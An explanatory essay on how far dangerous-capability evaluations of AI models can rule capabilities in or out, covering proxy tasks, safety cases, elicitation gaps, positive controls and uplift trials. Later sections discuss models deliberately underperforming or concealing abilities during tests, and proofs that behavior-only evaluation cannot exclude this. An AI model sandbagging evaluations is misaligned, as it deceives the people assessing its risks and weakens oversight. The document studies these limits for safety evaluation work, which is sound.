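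*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has added tasks that take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to find a model's upper limit, but open-ended tasks rely on human judgment, so graders may disagree about what counts as a success. Even on ordinary software tasks, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring.

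## From test tasks to the capability itself

Even a test with no grading errors shows only how well a system does the tasks in the test. Developers can't have someone build a biological weapon to find out whether a model could help, so they use proxy tasks that they can run safely instead. What they can conclude from a score depends on how success at the proxy relates to success at the real task.

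### Necessary and sufficient proxies

A proxy task is necessary if a system that can't do it can't do the dangerous task either. For instance, a model must be able to write working code to run a cyberattack on its own. A model that fails a basic programming test is therefore very unlikely to be able to run such an attack, which supports ruling out that capability. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a model can run one, because most people who can program couldn't break into a power company's network.

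A proxy task is sufficient if any system that can do it can also do the dangerous task. A model that breaks into a faithful copy of a power company's network could probably break into the real one, so success supports ruling the capability in. A model that fails might still be able to break into another company's network that is easier to attack, so failure doesn't support ruling the capability out.

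| Proxy | The system fails | The system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Supports a rule-out | Leaves the question open |
| Sufficient | Leaves the question open | Supports a rule-in |

Most real proxies only come close to being necessary or sufficient, so their results shift the odds without settling the question. If 95% of systems above the threshold pass a test, along with 60% of those below it, then a fail is 8 times as probable from a system below the threshold, but a pass is only 1.6 times as probable from one above it. If 30% of systems above the threshold pass a much harder test, along with 1% of those below it, then a pass is 30 times as probable from a system above the threshold, but a fail is only 1.4 times as probable from one below it.

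Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a rule-out fails if there is a route to the dangerous task that nobody anticipated. A model that can't find flaws in software might still get into a network by persuading an employee to hand over a password. They think developers may be able to justify a necessary proxy when the worry is misuse by people, provided the evaluators know the possible routes as well as an attacker would. They see no clear way to justify one for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might take a route that no human would.

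Passing a biology test is often weak evidence that a model has the capability a threshold describes. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a work plan from a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, warns that higher scores on knowledge tests may add little risk if an attacker still lacks materials, hands-on skill or a laboratory. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple statistics such as the length of the sequence. Passing such a test might not even show skill in biology.

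Testers can get closer to the real task by covering every step of it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the combined results give an estimate for the whole pathway. If there are five steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, independently, it completes all five in 33% of attempts. But if the user can recognize failures and try each step up to three times, the figure rises to 96%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the user, whose abilities the test doesn't measure.

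### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm if its developer deploys it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe several kinds. The simplest is the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. It has six premises:

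- A red team has identified strategies that users or the system itself could use to cause a catastrophe.
- A system that can't do the red team's proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks, even after developers fine-tune it to do them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has at these tasks.
- The system will go on failing them throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
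- The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and the system itself.

Test scores are evidence for only one of these premises, that the system fails the proxy tasks. The premise about fine-tuning concerns elicitation. For the premise about deployment, developers have to consider what the system might learn later. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that learns missing steps in weapons development from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can train the model further.

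The premise that a proxy is necessary can fail even in simple cases. As one example, Clymer and colleagues use setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, as a proxy for an AI system's ability to survive and make money on the internet. A system that failed this test could still earn money elsewhere, so this proxy would need others alongside it.

Red teams will also miss strategies, and they probably won't find the best software to build around a model. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task as well. If a system fails these too, moderate improvements after release are unlikely to make it dangerous. They think this argument could be very strong when the margin is large. But they don't expect it to work for much more capable systems, since a system that could automate half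 of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out the argument for cyberattacks. They start with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxies are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer claims that the system can't raise a non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker. To set the cutoff score, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the system.

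The template concentrates on the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a system that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. For new kinds of attack it relies on monitoring after release, because nobody can list them in advance. Goemans and colleagues also set out "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. One is that the company wants to release the system, so evaluators may be tempted to pick tasks it does badly. Another is that governments keep some attack methods secret. Scores on separate tasks may also fail to show what a system can do when it combines its skills.

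Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that developers could attach probabilities. If each of the six premises of an inability argument independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 74%. To raise that to 99%, each premise would need a probability of about 99.8%. A system may be harmless even if a premise is false, so these figures measure only the support the argument gives.

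### What Opus 5's biology scores support

Anthropic used three automated tests to look for abilities relevant to known biological weapons, the subject of its CB-1 threshold. It set "benchmarks of notable capability" for each test.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | A score above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology quiz with images | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.59 |
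| Evading DNA synthesis screening | All 10 pathogens, on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |

The threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, so none of these lines is the threshold itself. In the long virology tasks, an AI agent works through the design of a complex process for acquiring a virus. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for descriptions of the tests. It doesn't explain why it uses 0.80 or how much a model with that score would help a novice in a real laboratory.

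A line this high is also poorly suited to ruling out danger. A model at 0.79 can do nearly everything that a model at 0.81 can, so a score just below 0.80 would have been little evidence that Opus 5 was harmless. A rule-out needs a line low enough that any system below it clearly lacks an ability the attacker needs. The 0.80 line works better as a warning that a model is doing well.

The expert average on the quiz is easier to interpret. A model that knows less virology than the experts probably can't replace their advice, so a score below theirs could support a rule-out. Opus 5 scored more than two and a half times the expert average, so the quiz no longer supports a rule-out. It doesn't support a rule-in either, because answering questions about laboratory work is only part of doing it.

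Opus 5 fell short of the pass mark on the screening test, but this is weak evidence of inability. An attacker needs only one pathogen, and Opus 5 designed viable DNA fragments for seven that evaded at least one screening method. The result is also noisy, since a model that succeeds with 90% of pathogens would miss a perfect score on a random set of ten about 65% of the time.

Anthropic has a separate "high concern" level for a model that evades every screening method for at least one pathogen. A model could therefore reach high concern without reaching low concern if it evaded every method for one pathogen but failed with the other nine. Anthropic says it isn't confident that differences between models on this test would carry over to evading real-world screening.

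The CB-2 threshold, for novel weapons, has two automated tests. Opus 5 passed the first line on the RNA design task. In the other test, it had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. The passing line was the accuracy of a simple method using ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Opus 5 beat it using only its own knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic regards passing each test as necessary but not sufficient for reaching the threshold.

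Once a model passes a rule-out test, its developer can look for a harder task that the capability still requires, argue that safeguards will prevent harm even if the model has the capability, or treat the model as above the threshold, as Anthropic did for CB-1. The exact scores matter much less if the developer takes the last option. Anthropic would presumably have applied the same protections if Opus 5 had scored 0.75 on the virology tasks, and it says that deciding precisely whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential" once the safeguards are in place.

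### Human baselines and saturation

A human baseline is only useful if the people and the model took the same test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from the virology quiz. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI ran an early version in which the model chose a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which helped develop the quiz, required models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that did not appear in the easier format.

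The experts' average of 22% comes from the harder format, so comparing it with o3's 59% on the easier one would greatly overstate the model's lead. In the same format, o3 still scored about twice as high as the experts.

Leaving out the expert baseline can mislead readers in the other direction. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models on six chemistry and biology tests and found a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, they found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. So none of the six tests gave much support for ruling out the capability on the grounds that the model falls short of experts.

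A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scored 0.45, 0.47 and 0.56 on the virology quiz, all at least twice the expert average of 0.221. Their scores still differ, but all three pass a line set at the expert average. If nearly all new models pass a line, whether they are dangerous or not, the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1. A higher line helps only if evaluators have some reason to think that a dangerous model would have to reach it.

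### When results in some settings carry over to others

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when tests in some settings can establish how a model performs in others. They define a setting as a probability distribution over tasks. For example, one hospital might send a model mostly questions about children, and another mostly questions about surgery. The goal is to estimate the model's average score in every setting at once.

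If the settings share tasks, testers can use one set of results for all of them. They draw tasks from a common distribution q, and to estimate the average for setting i, they weight the result on each task z by pᵢ(z)/q(z), where pᵢ(z) is the probability of that task in the setting. (Angell and colleagues used the same idea, importance sampling, to estimate rare harmful answers.) Large weights make an estimate noisy. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the weights are from 1:

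χ²(pᵢ, q) = Σ q(z) [pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1]²

Testers choose q to make the largest of these values, across all the settings, as small as possible. Wu and colleagues call the result the chi-squared radius, V. With m settings, an allowed error of ε and a chance δ that any estimate is further off than that, the number of tests they need is at most proportional to

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

If 1,000 settings each draw their tasks evenly from a different half of one shared pool, and testers sample evenly from the whole pool, then every weight is 0 or 2 and V is at most 1. If the settings have no tasks in common, V is 999, and the formula gives about 500 times as many tests. Wu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the weights, the dependence on V is unavoidable.

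This method requires testers to know the probability of each task in each setting. If a setting includes tasks that the test never does, the weights are also undefined and V is infinite. Dangerous capability tests have this problem because they deliberately leave out the final weapon or the attack on a real target. Random sampling can show how well a model does on tasks like those in the test, but inferring how well it would do on the missing tasks requires some other justification.

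### Why testing cannot certify every case

Some claims are about every case rather than an average, such as "this model never gets a sum wrong" or "no prompt will get this model to design a weapon". Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, can't in general establish such claims.

They consider systems that take a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The testers want to know how many inputs make the system fail, give or take M. If they can try only T inputs, no method is right at least two-thirds of the time for every system, whenever n is large enough and

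T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on a hidden block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. With n = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If a system fails on a randomly placed block of 275,000 of them, a million tests have only about a 25% chance of hitting the block. Otherwise, the results are identical to those of a flawless system. Such a system can be simple, since it only needs to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

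The same calculation applies if the block contains the prompts on which a model succeeds at something dangerous. If a million random tests produced no successes, the rule of three would still put an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the average success rate, but someone who had worked out how to find prompts in the block could succeed every time.

The theorem covers Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no test works for every possible system, but not how often real models have hidden blocks like this.

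Testers can learn much more from each test if they know something about how a system's answers to different inputs are related. For example, a parity function reports whether certain digits of a binary input contain an odd number of ones, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If testers know that a system computes some parity function, the wrong one will pass 20 random tests only about once in a million times. Without that knowledge, testers would learn almost nothing about untested inputs from the same 20 results.

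Nobody has a guarantee of this kind for language models, but weaker regularities could help. If models that fail easy versions of a task nearly always fail harder ones, developers can use easy tasks to rule out hard ones, as in Clymer and colleagues' margin of safety. METR makes a related assumption when it fits a smooth curve to success rates on tasks of increasing length. Evaluators can check such a pattern by using the results of models they have already tested to predict how those models will do on new tasks. A model that does badly on easy tasks but well on some hard ones would be a reason to distrust the pattern.

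Inspecting a model's internals might reveal connections that its outputs don't, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who certifies a capability should state which assumptions about the tasks the guarantee depends on.

### Which result would change the conclusion?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complains that AI companies publish test scores and a conclusion but seldom explain how one leads to the other. OpenAI, for example, said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and nearly saturated the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain why it still placed o3 below its High threshold or what score would have led it to decide otherwise.

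Stein-Perlman makes similar criticisms of the other developers. He thinks Google DeepMind's results on cyberattacks looked low enough to be reassuring, but the company didn't state its thresholds. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or say which tests its conclusion depended on. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic described one set of biology tests as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. In its report on Claude 4, it cited results below the threshold on the same tests without mentioning that earlier judgment.

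In a reply to the essay, one reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use in practice. That is a reasonable argument against concluding from a high score that a model has the capability, but it doesn't justify concluding that the model lacks it. The reader also couldn't see why, on this view, Anthropic had judged one Claude 4 model possibly dangerous and the other not.

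*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard, calls for developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would have led them to a different overall conclusion. It grades only how well a developer reports its tests, so a poor test can still get full marks.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part, which suggests that developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. But no report gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been different. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance but had not published them in enough detail, and Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests without saying how they combined. Safety policies can have the same problem.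 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 10% for quantitative thresholds, because the policy named tests but not the scores that would trigger protections.

Similarly, readers can't tell from Anthropic's lines for Opus 5 which scores would have led to a different verdict, because the model passed the first line on both CB-2 tests and Anthropic still placed it below CB-2.

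Developers have some good reasons for not saying more. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends that they share detailed interpretations of biology tests only within trusted networks, since the details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive material to an independent party and publish that party's statement. Reed and colleagues also accept that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together when the science is so unsettled, and recommend that they publish, before the tests, a nonbinding example of results that would point to a higher risk.

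Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below its critical level. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the critical level, and the company applied precautionary protections. An alert threshold lets a developer respond to a worrying score without claiming that the model has the dangerous capability.

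Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to go much further. Developers would have to list and justify every assumption behind their evaluations, including the claim that their proxies are necessary, and outside experts would review the list. If the justifications were inadequate, development would stop. Barnett and Thiergart say developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt a lot of work on systems that may be harmless. A milder version would let the work continue but bar the developer from citing the tests as proof that a capability is absent.

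## Low scores and the model's best performance

A model may fail only because of the instructions, tools and budget it was given, so its score is direct evidence of the minimum it can do. Testers can treat the score as evidence of the maximum only if they have some reason to think a better attempt would not have scored much higher.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. After the Naptime project built better software around the model, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

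A model's best performance can exceed its score because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, as in this case, or because someone finds a way to improve it after release. The model may also be refusing the task or possibly concealing an ability. Testers can address weak elicitation by working harder at it, and can allow for later improvements by leaving a margin below the threshold. If the model may be refusing or concealing, they need evidence that it is cooperating.

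### How far better elicitation raises scores

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much performance testers miss by stopping too soon. They gave six recent models far more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than most published tests allow. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except that the gain from a larger token budget on HealthBench is in that test's own points.

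| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
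| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. They also varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

A model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later submitted a different answer. This scoring overstates the performance users get if they can't recognize a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't.

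Testers can also check whether a score is still rising at the largest token budget they tried. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half that budget from the score at the full budget and divide by log₁₀ 2, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 33% with 50 million. The rate is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If that rate continued, the model would reach 50% with about 50 times the full budget, or 2.5 billion tokens.

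In a set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens, so the results don't show any model's best performance. A score that stops rising as the model uses more tokens is better evidence of a limit, but only for that way of using them. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. A fixed token budget that was generous for last year's model may therefore understate the best performance of this year's model by more.

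Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that organizes a model's steps and gives it tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a test of general research tasks. On the harder of two levels, the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder level Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did.

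The 28-point figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the scaffold's design may not explain the whole gap. But a tester who picked the worst combination would have understated Opus's ability either way.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model to stop refusing, then gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology tasks.

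On one written biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it passed the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

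Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve the results. That is consistent with the gains from repeated submission. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong one in 40%, the most common answer will be wrong, but a user who can check each answer will soon find the right one. Testers should choose the method that matches what a real user could do.

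### Allowances for later improvement

Even careful testers can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet, so some developers add a safety margin to account for them. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly used a "safety buffer". The developer tests for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and strengthens its protections when it finds them. This works only if the weaker abilities appear first, and early enough for the developer to respond. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on either, since a single advance in training or elicitation could produce both kinds of ability at once.

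Another approach is to put as much effort into testing the model as a likely attacker would put into using it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's policy that requires elicitation resources to be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The reviewers scored this part of the policy 75% and wanted it to state the resources it assumes attackers have and the amount of computing power used for fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a test was thorough enough.

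Models with public weights need a larger allowance for performance above the measured score, because users can retrain them and the developer can't take the weights back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends more conservative capability thresholds for these models than for models that a company runs on its own servers. A company that keeps its weights private can test again when a better scaffold appears, and restrict access if the result is worrying. This works only if the weights stay secure, because a thief could modify them as freely as a user of an open model.

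Testers can't easily tell how large the allowance should be. Suppose the threshold in the hacking test had been a 50% success rate, and the testers had added 40 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5%. They would have concluded that the model was below the threshold, at 45%, but it reached 71% with the Naptime software.

That gain of 66 points is larger than the distance from zero to the threshold, so if testers simply added it to a model's score, even a score of zero would end up above the threshold. They could instead express the gain in odds, which rose from 1 to 19 to about 2.4 to 1, a factor of about 47. If the same factor applied to another model, its measured success rate would have to be below about 2.1% to keep its best rate under 50%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 141 independent attempts without a success. However, nobody has shown that gains multiply the odds by a constant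 factor, and one dramatic case is a poor guide to the average gain.

In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) expect better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins. But they conclude that tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". This conclusion is probably too broad for abilities far beyond a weak model, but it fits cases where better elicitation could plausibly bring the model over the threshold.

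### What a positive control adds

Failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability if a model with that capability would probably have passed. Testers can check this by counting how often a positive control, a model known to have the capability, passes the same test.

Kaur uses two rates to calculate how much evidence a failure provides. The detection rate, q₁, is the chance that a model with the capability succeeds on the test. The firing rate, q₀, is the chance that a model without the capability succeeds. Such a model might succeed by luck, because the answers leaked into its training data, or because the testers did the hard part themselves.

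A capable model fails one run with probability 1 − q₁, and an incapable one with probability 1 − q₀. If n independent runs all fail, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In Kaur's hypothetical red-team campaign, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, which gives the earlier odds of 9 to 1. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so this failed campaign provides log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, each failure gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.10/0.15. Five failed campaigns then give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 2.92 bits, which is less than the single campaign provided. If a red team reports only its 90% success rate against capable models, readers don't know q₀ and can't tell which of these cases applies.

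In the formula, n is the number of whole campaigns, not prompts, because one early mistake in a campaign can make every later prompt fail. Counting 100 such prompts as 100 trials would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 9¹⁰⁰ to 1.

For a rule-out, the detection rate (q₁) usually matters more than the firing rate (q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is zero, one failed run gives odds of 10 to 1. Raising q₀ to 30% lowers those odds to 7 to 1, while lowering q₁ to 50% instead lowers them to 2 to 1. Testers who can't measure q₀ can use a cautious upper limit for it, which gives the weakest odds consistent with what they know.

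They also need enough runs on the positive control. If the control succeeds in all of 10 independent runs, the detection rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence. If there are no false successes, one failure by the new model then supports odds of only about 3.9 to 1. To support odds of 20 to 1, the control would have to succeed in all of 59 runs. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their tests detect these models' capability.

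A control is useful only if the new model would respond to the test much as the control does. After Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo could serve as a control for the original hacking test, and its result showed that the test could miss a very capable model. If no model is known to have an ability, testers can ask a human expert to take the test. The expert's success would show that the task is possible with the tools provided, but not that the testers know how to elicit a model's best performance.

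### When the model may not cooperate

The detection rate from a positive control can be too high if the new model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The most common example is refusal, which testers can usually see. A model might also deliberately do worse than it could, and its failures might then look like any other model's.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that evaluators who see only a model's behavior can't exclude this. The theory describes each model and evaluator by which inputs it can tell apart. A model must give the same reply to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

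In Mahran's example, the inputs are worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator looks only at the final answer. One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, while another reads only the answer. The first model can ignore the reasoning and reply exactly as the second would, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. But the evaluator can detect the error of a third model, which mistakes an 8 for a 3. This model gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so it fails one of them if the evaluator expects different replies.

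In general, a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can produce the weaker model's behavior exactly. If it does, no evaluator can distinguish the two by behavior alone, however many questions they ask. Passing a test can therefore establish a minimum level of ability, but failing it establishes a maximum only if the model cooperates, meaning it uses the abilities it has. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers inability from behavior alone in a safety case must assume cooperation. This applies to the inability argument if test scores are its only evidence.

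The proof makes several simplifying assumptions. A model's reply depends only on the current input, not on earlier questions, and any random choice in producing the reply counts as part of that input. Any two inputs look either identical or different, with no degrees of similarity. To be sure of exposing a weakness, the evaluator must also test every relevant input, which is impossible in practice.

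The theory also doesn't address whether a model could work out exactly how the weaker model would reply, which may be difficult, or whether it would have any reason to give those replies. Telling inputs apart is only a small part of ability. A system that can copy its input counts as telling every input apart, even if it understands none of them, so passing Mahran's tests shows very little about whether a model could design a weapon.

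Mahran's result rules out proof from behavior alone, but a failed test can still be strong evidence of incapability if cooperation is likely. Let c be the probability that a capable model would cooperate, and q₁ the detection rate among cooperative capable models. If there are no false successes, a capable model fails one run with probability 1 − cq₁, and an incapable model always fails. If q₁ is 95%, a failure is about 17 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one when c is 99%, but only about 4 times as likely when c is 80%.

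More runs can't make up for a low c if uncooperative models fail every time. If c is 80%, even an unlimited number of failures gives odds of no more than 5 to 1 against the capability. The same limit applies if 20% of capable models need a tool that the testers never provide. Testers can't reliably estimate c from behavior alone, so they have to justify its value in some other way.

The assumption matters less for misuse than for threats from an AI system acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, evaluators need to find only what human attackers could get out of the model. An ability that no one can elicit doesn't help a terrorist, though someone may later find a way to elicit it. For a system acting on its own, evaluators would have to find every ability the system itself could use.

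### Evidence to support cooperation

Testers might check whether a model is cooperating by comparing its scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills. If it does well on the harmless tasks but badly on the dangerous ones, testers have reason to suspect that it is refusing or not trying. Consistent scores are somewhat reassuring. But Mahran points out that behavior is evidence of concealment only if testers know how an honest model of that ability would behave. A detector that treats low scores as suspicious would also flag models that are simply weak, so its developers should test it on such models first.

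Asking the model what it can do doesn't solve the problem either. A test can expose a false claim of ability, but if the model denies an ability it has and also fails the test, the result will be consistent with its denial.

When a model imitates a weaker one imperfectly, a more discerning evaluator can help if it asks a question on which the two models' replies differ and notices the difference. Several evaluators who notice different things can do better than any one of them, but rerunning the same judge doesn't help it notice new kinds of differences. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator can detect it from behavior alone.

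Changing the model is more promising, because Mahran's proof covers only a fixed one. Mahran cites experiments in which researchers trained models to withhold an ability and then often recovered it by fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations. Wallace and colleagues likewise removed one reason for low scores by training against refusals. Fine-tuning may also teach a model something new, but for a model with public weights this hardly matters, since users could do the same training.

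Barnett and Thiergart argue, however, that fine-tuning works best where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws. If a model could find kinds of flaw that no human has discovered, nobody would have the examples needed to bring that ability out.

Testers can also use evidence that the model doesn't control, such as a system log that it can't write to or measurements of its internal activity. If this evidence contradicts the model's answers, it can expose a false impression. The model's written reasoning is less independent because the model produces both the reasoning and the answer. If an internal measurement shows that the model represents two inputs differently, the model distinguishes them, but a measurement that shows no difference may have lost the relevant information.

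## Uplift trials with human participants

Researchers can run a randomized trial to directly measure how much a model helps the people who use it, which tests of the model alone can't show. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give only one group access to the model, and set both groups the same task. The uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Researchers compare this ratio with a threshold stated as a multiple, such as 2x or 5x.

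Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so any difference too large to be luck probably comes from the model. The multiple also depends on what the control group can use. Anthropic gives its control groups the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. A control group with only textbooks would probably do worse, which would make the same model seem to provide more uplift.

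Few companies run human uplift trials. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists a trial only for Anthropic.

### Why ratios are noisy

Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it, a ratio of 3. By luck, the control group could easily have had 3 successes or 7, and the ratio would then have been 5 or about 2.1. To calculate the uncertainty, statisticians use the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of approximately

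√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀)

Here a and b are the numbers of successes with and without the model, and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. The smaller number of successes contributes most of the error. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 7.9. With 75 and 25 successes, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run only from 2.1 to 4.3.

A control group may also have no successes, which leaves the ratio of the two groups' success rates undefined. With 20 people in the control group and a true success rate of 5%, this happens 36% of the time.

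A high success rate in the control group causes a different problem, because it limits how large a ratio the trial can show. If 55% of people succeed without the model, even a model that made everyone succeed would give a ratio of only 1.8, so a trial of that task could never show a doubling.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

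The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a list of goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or teacher. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

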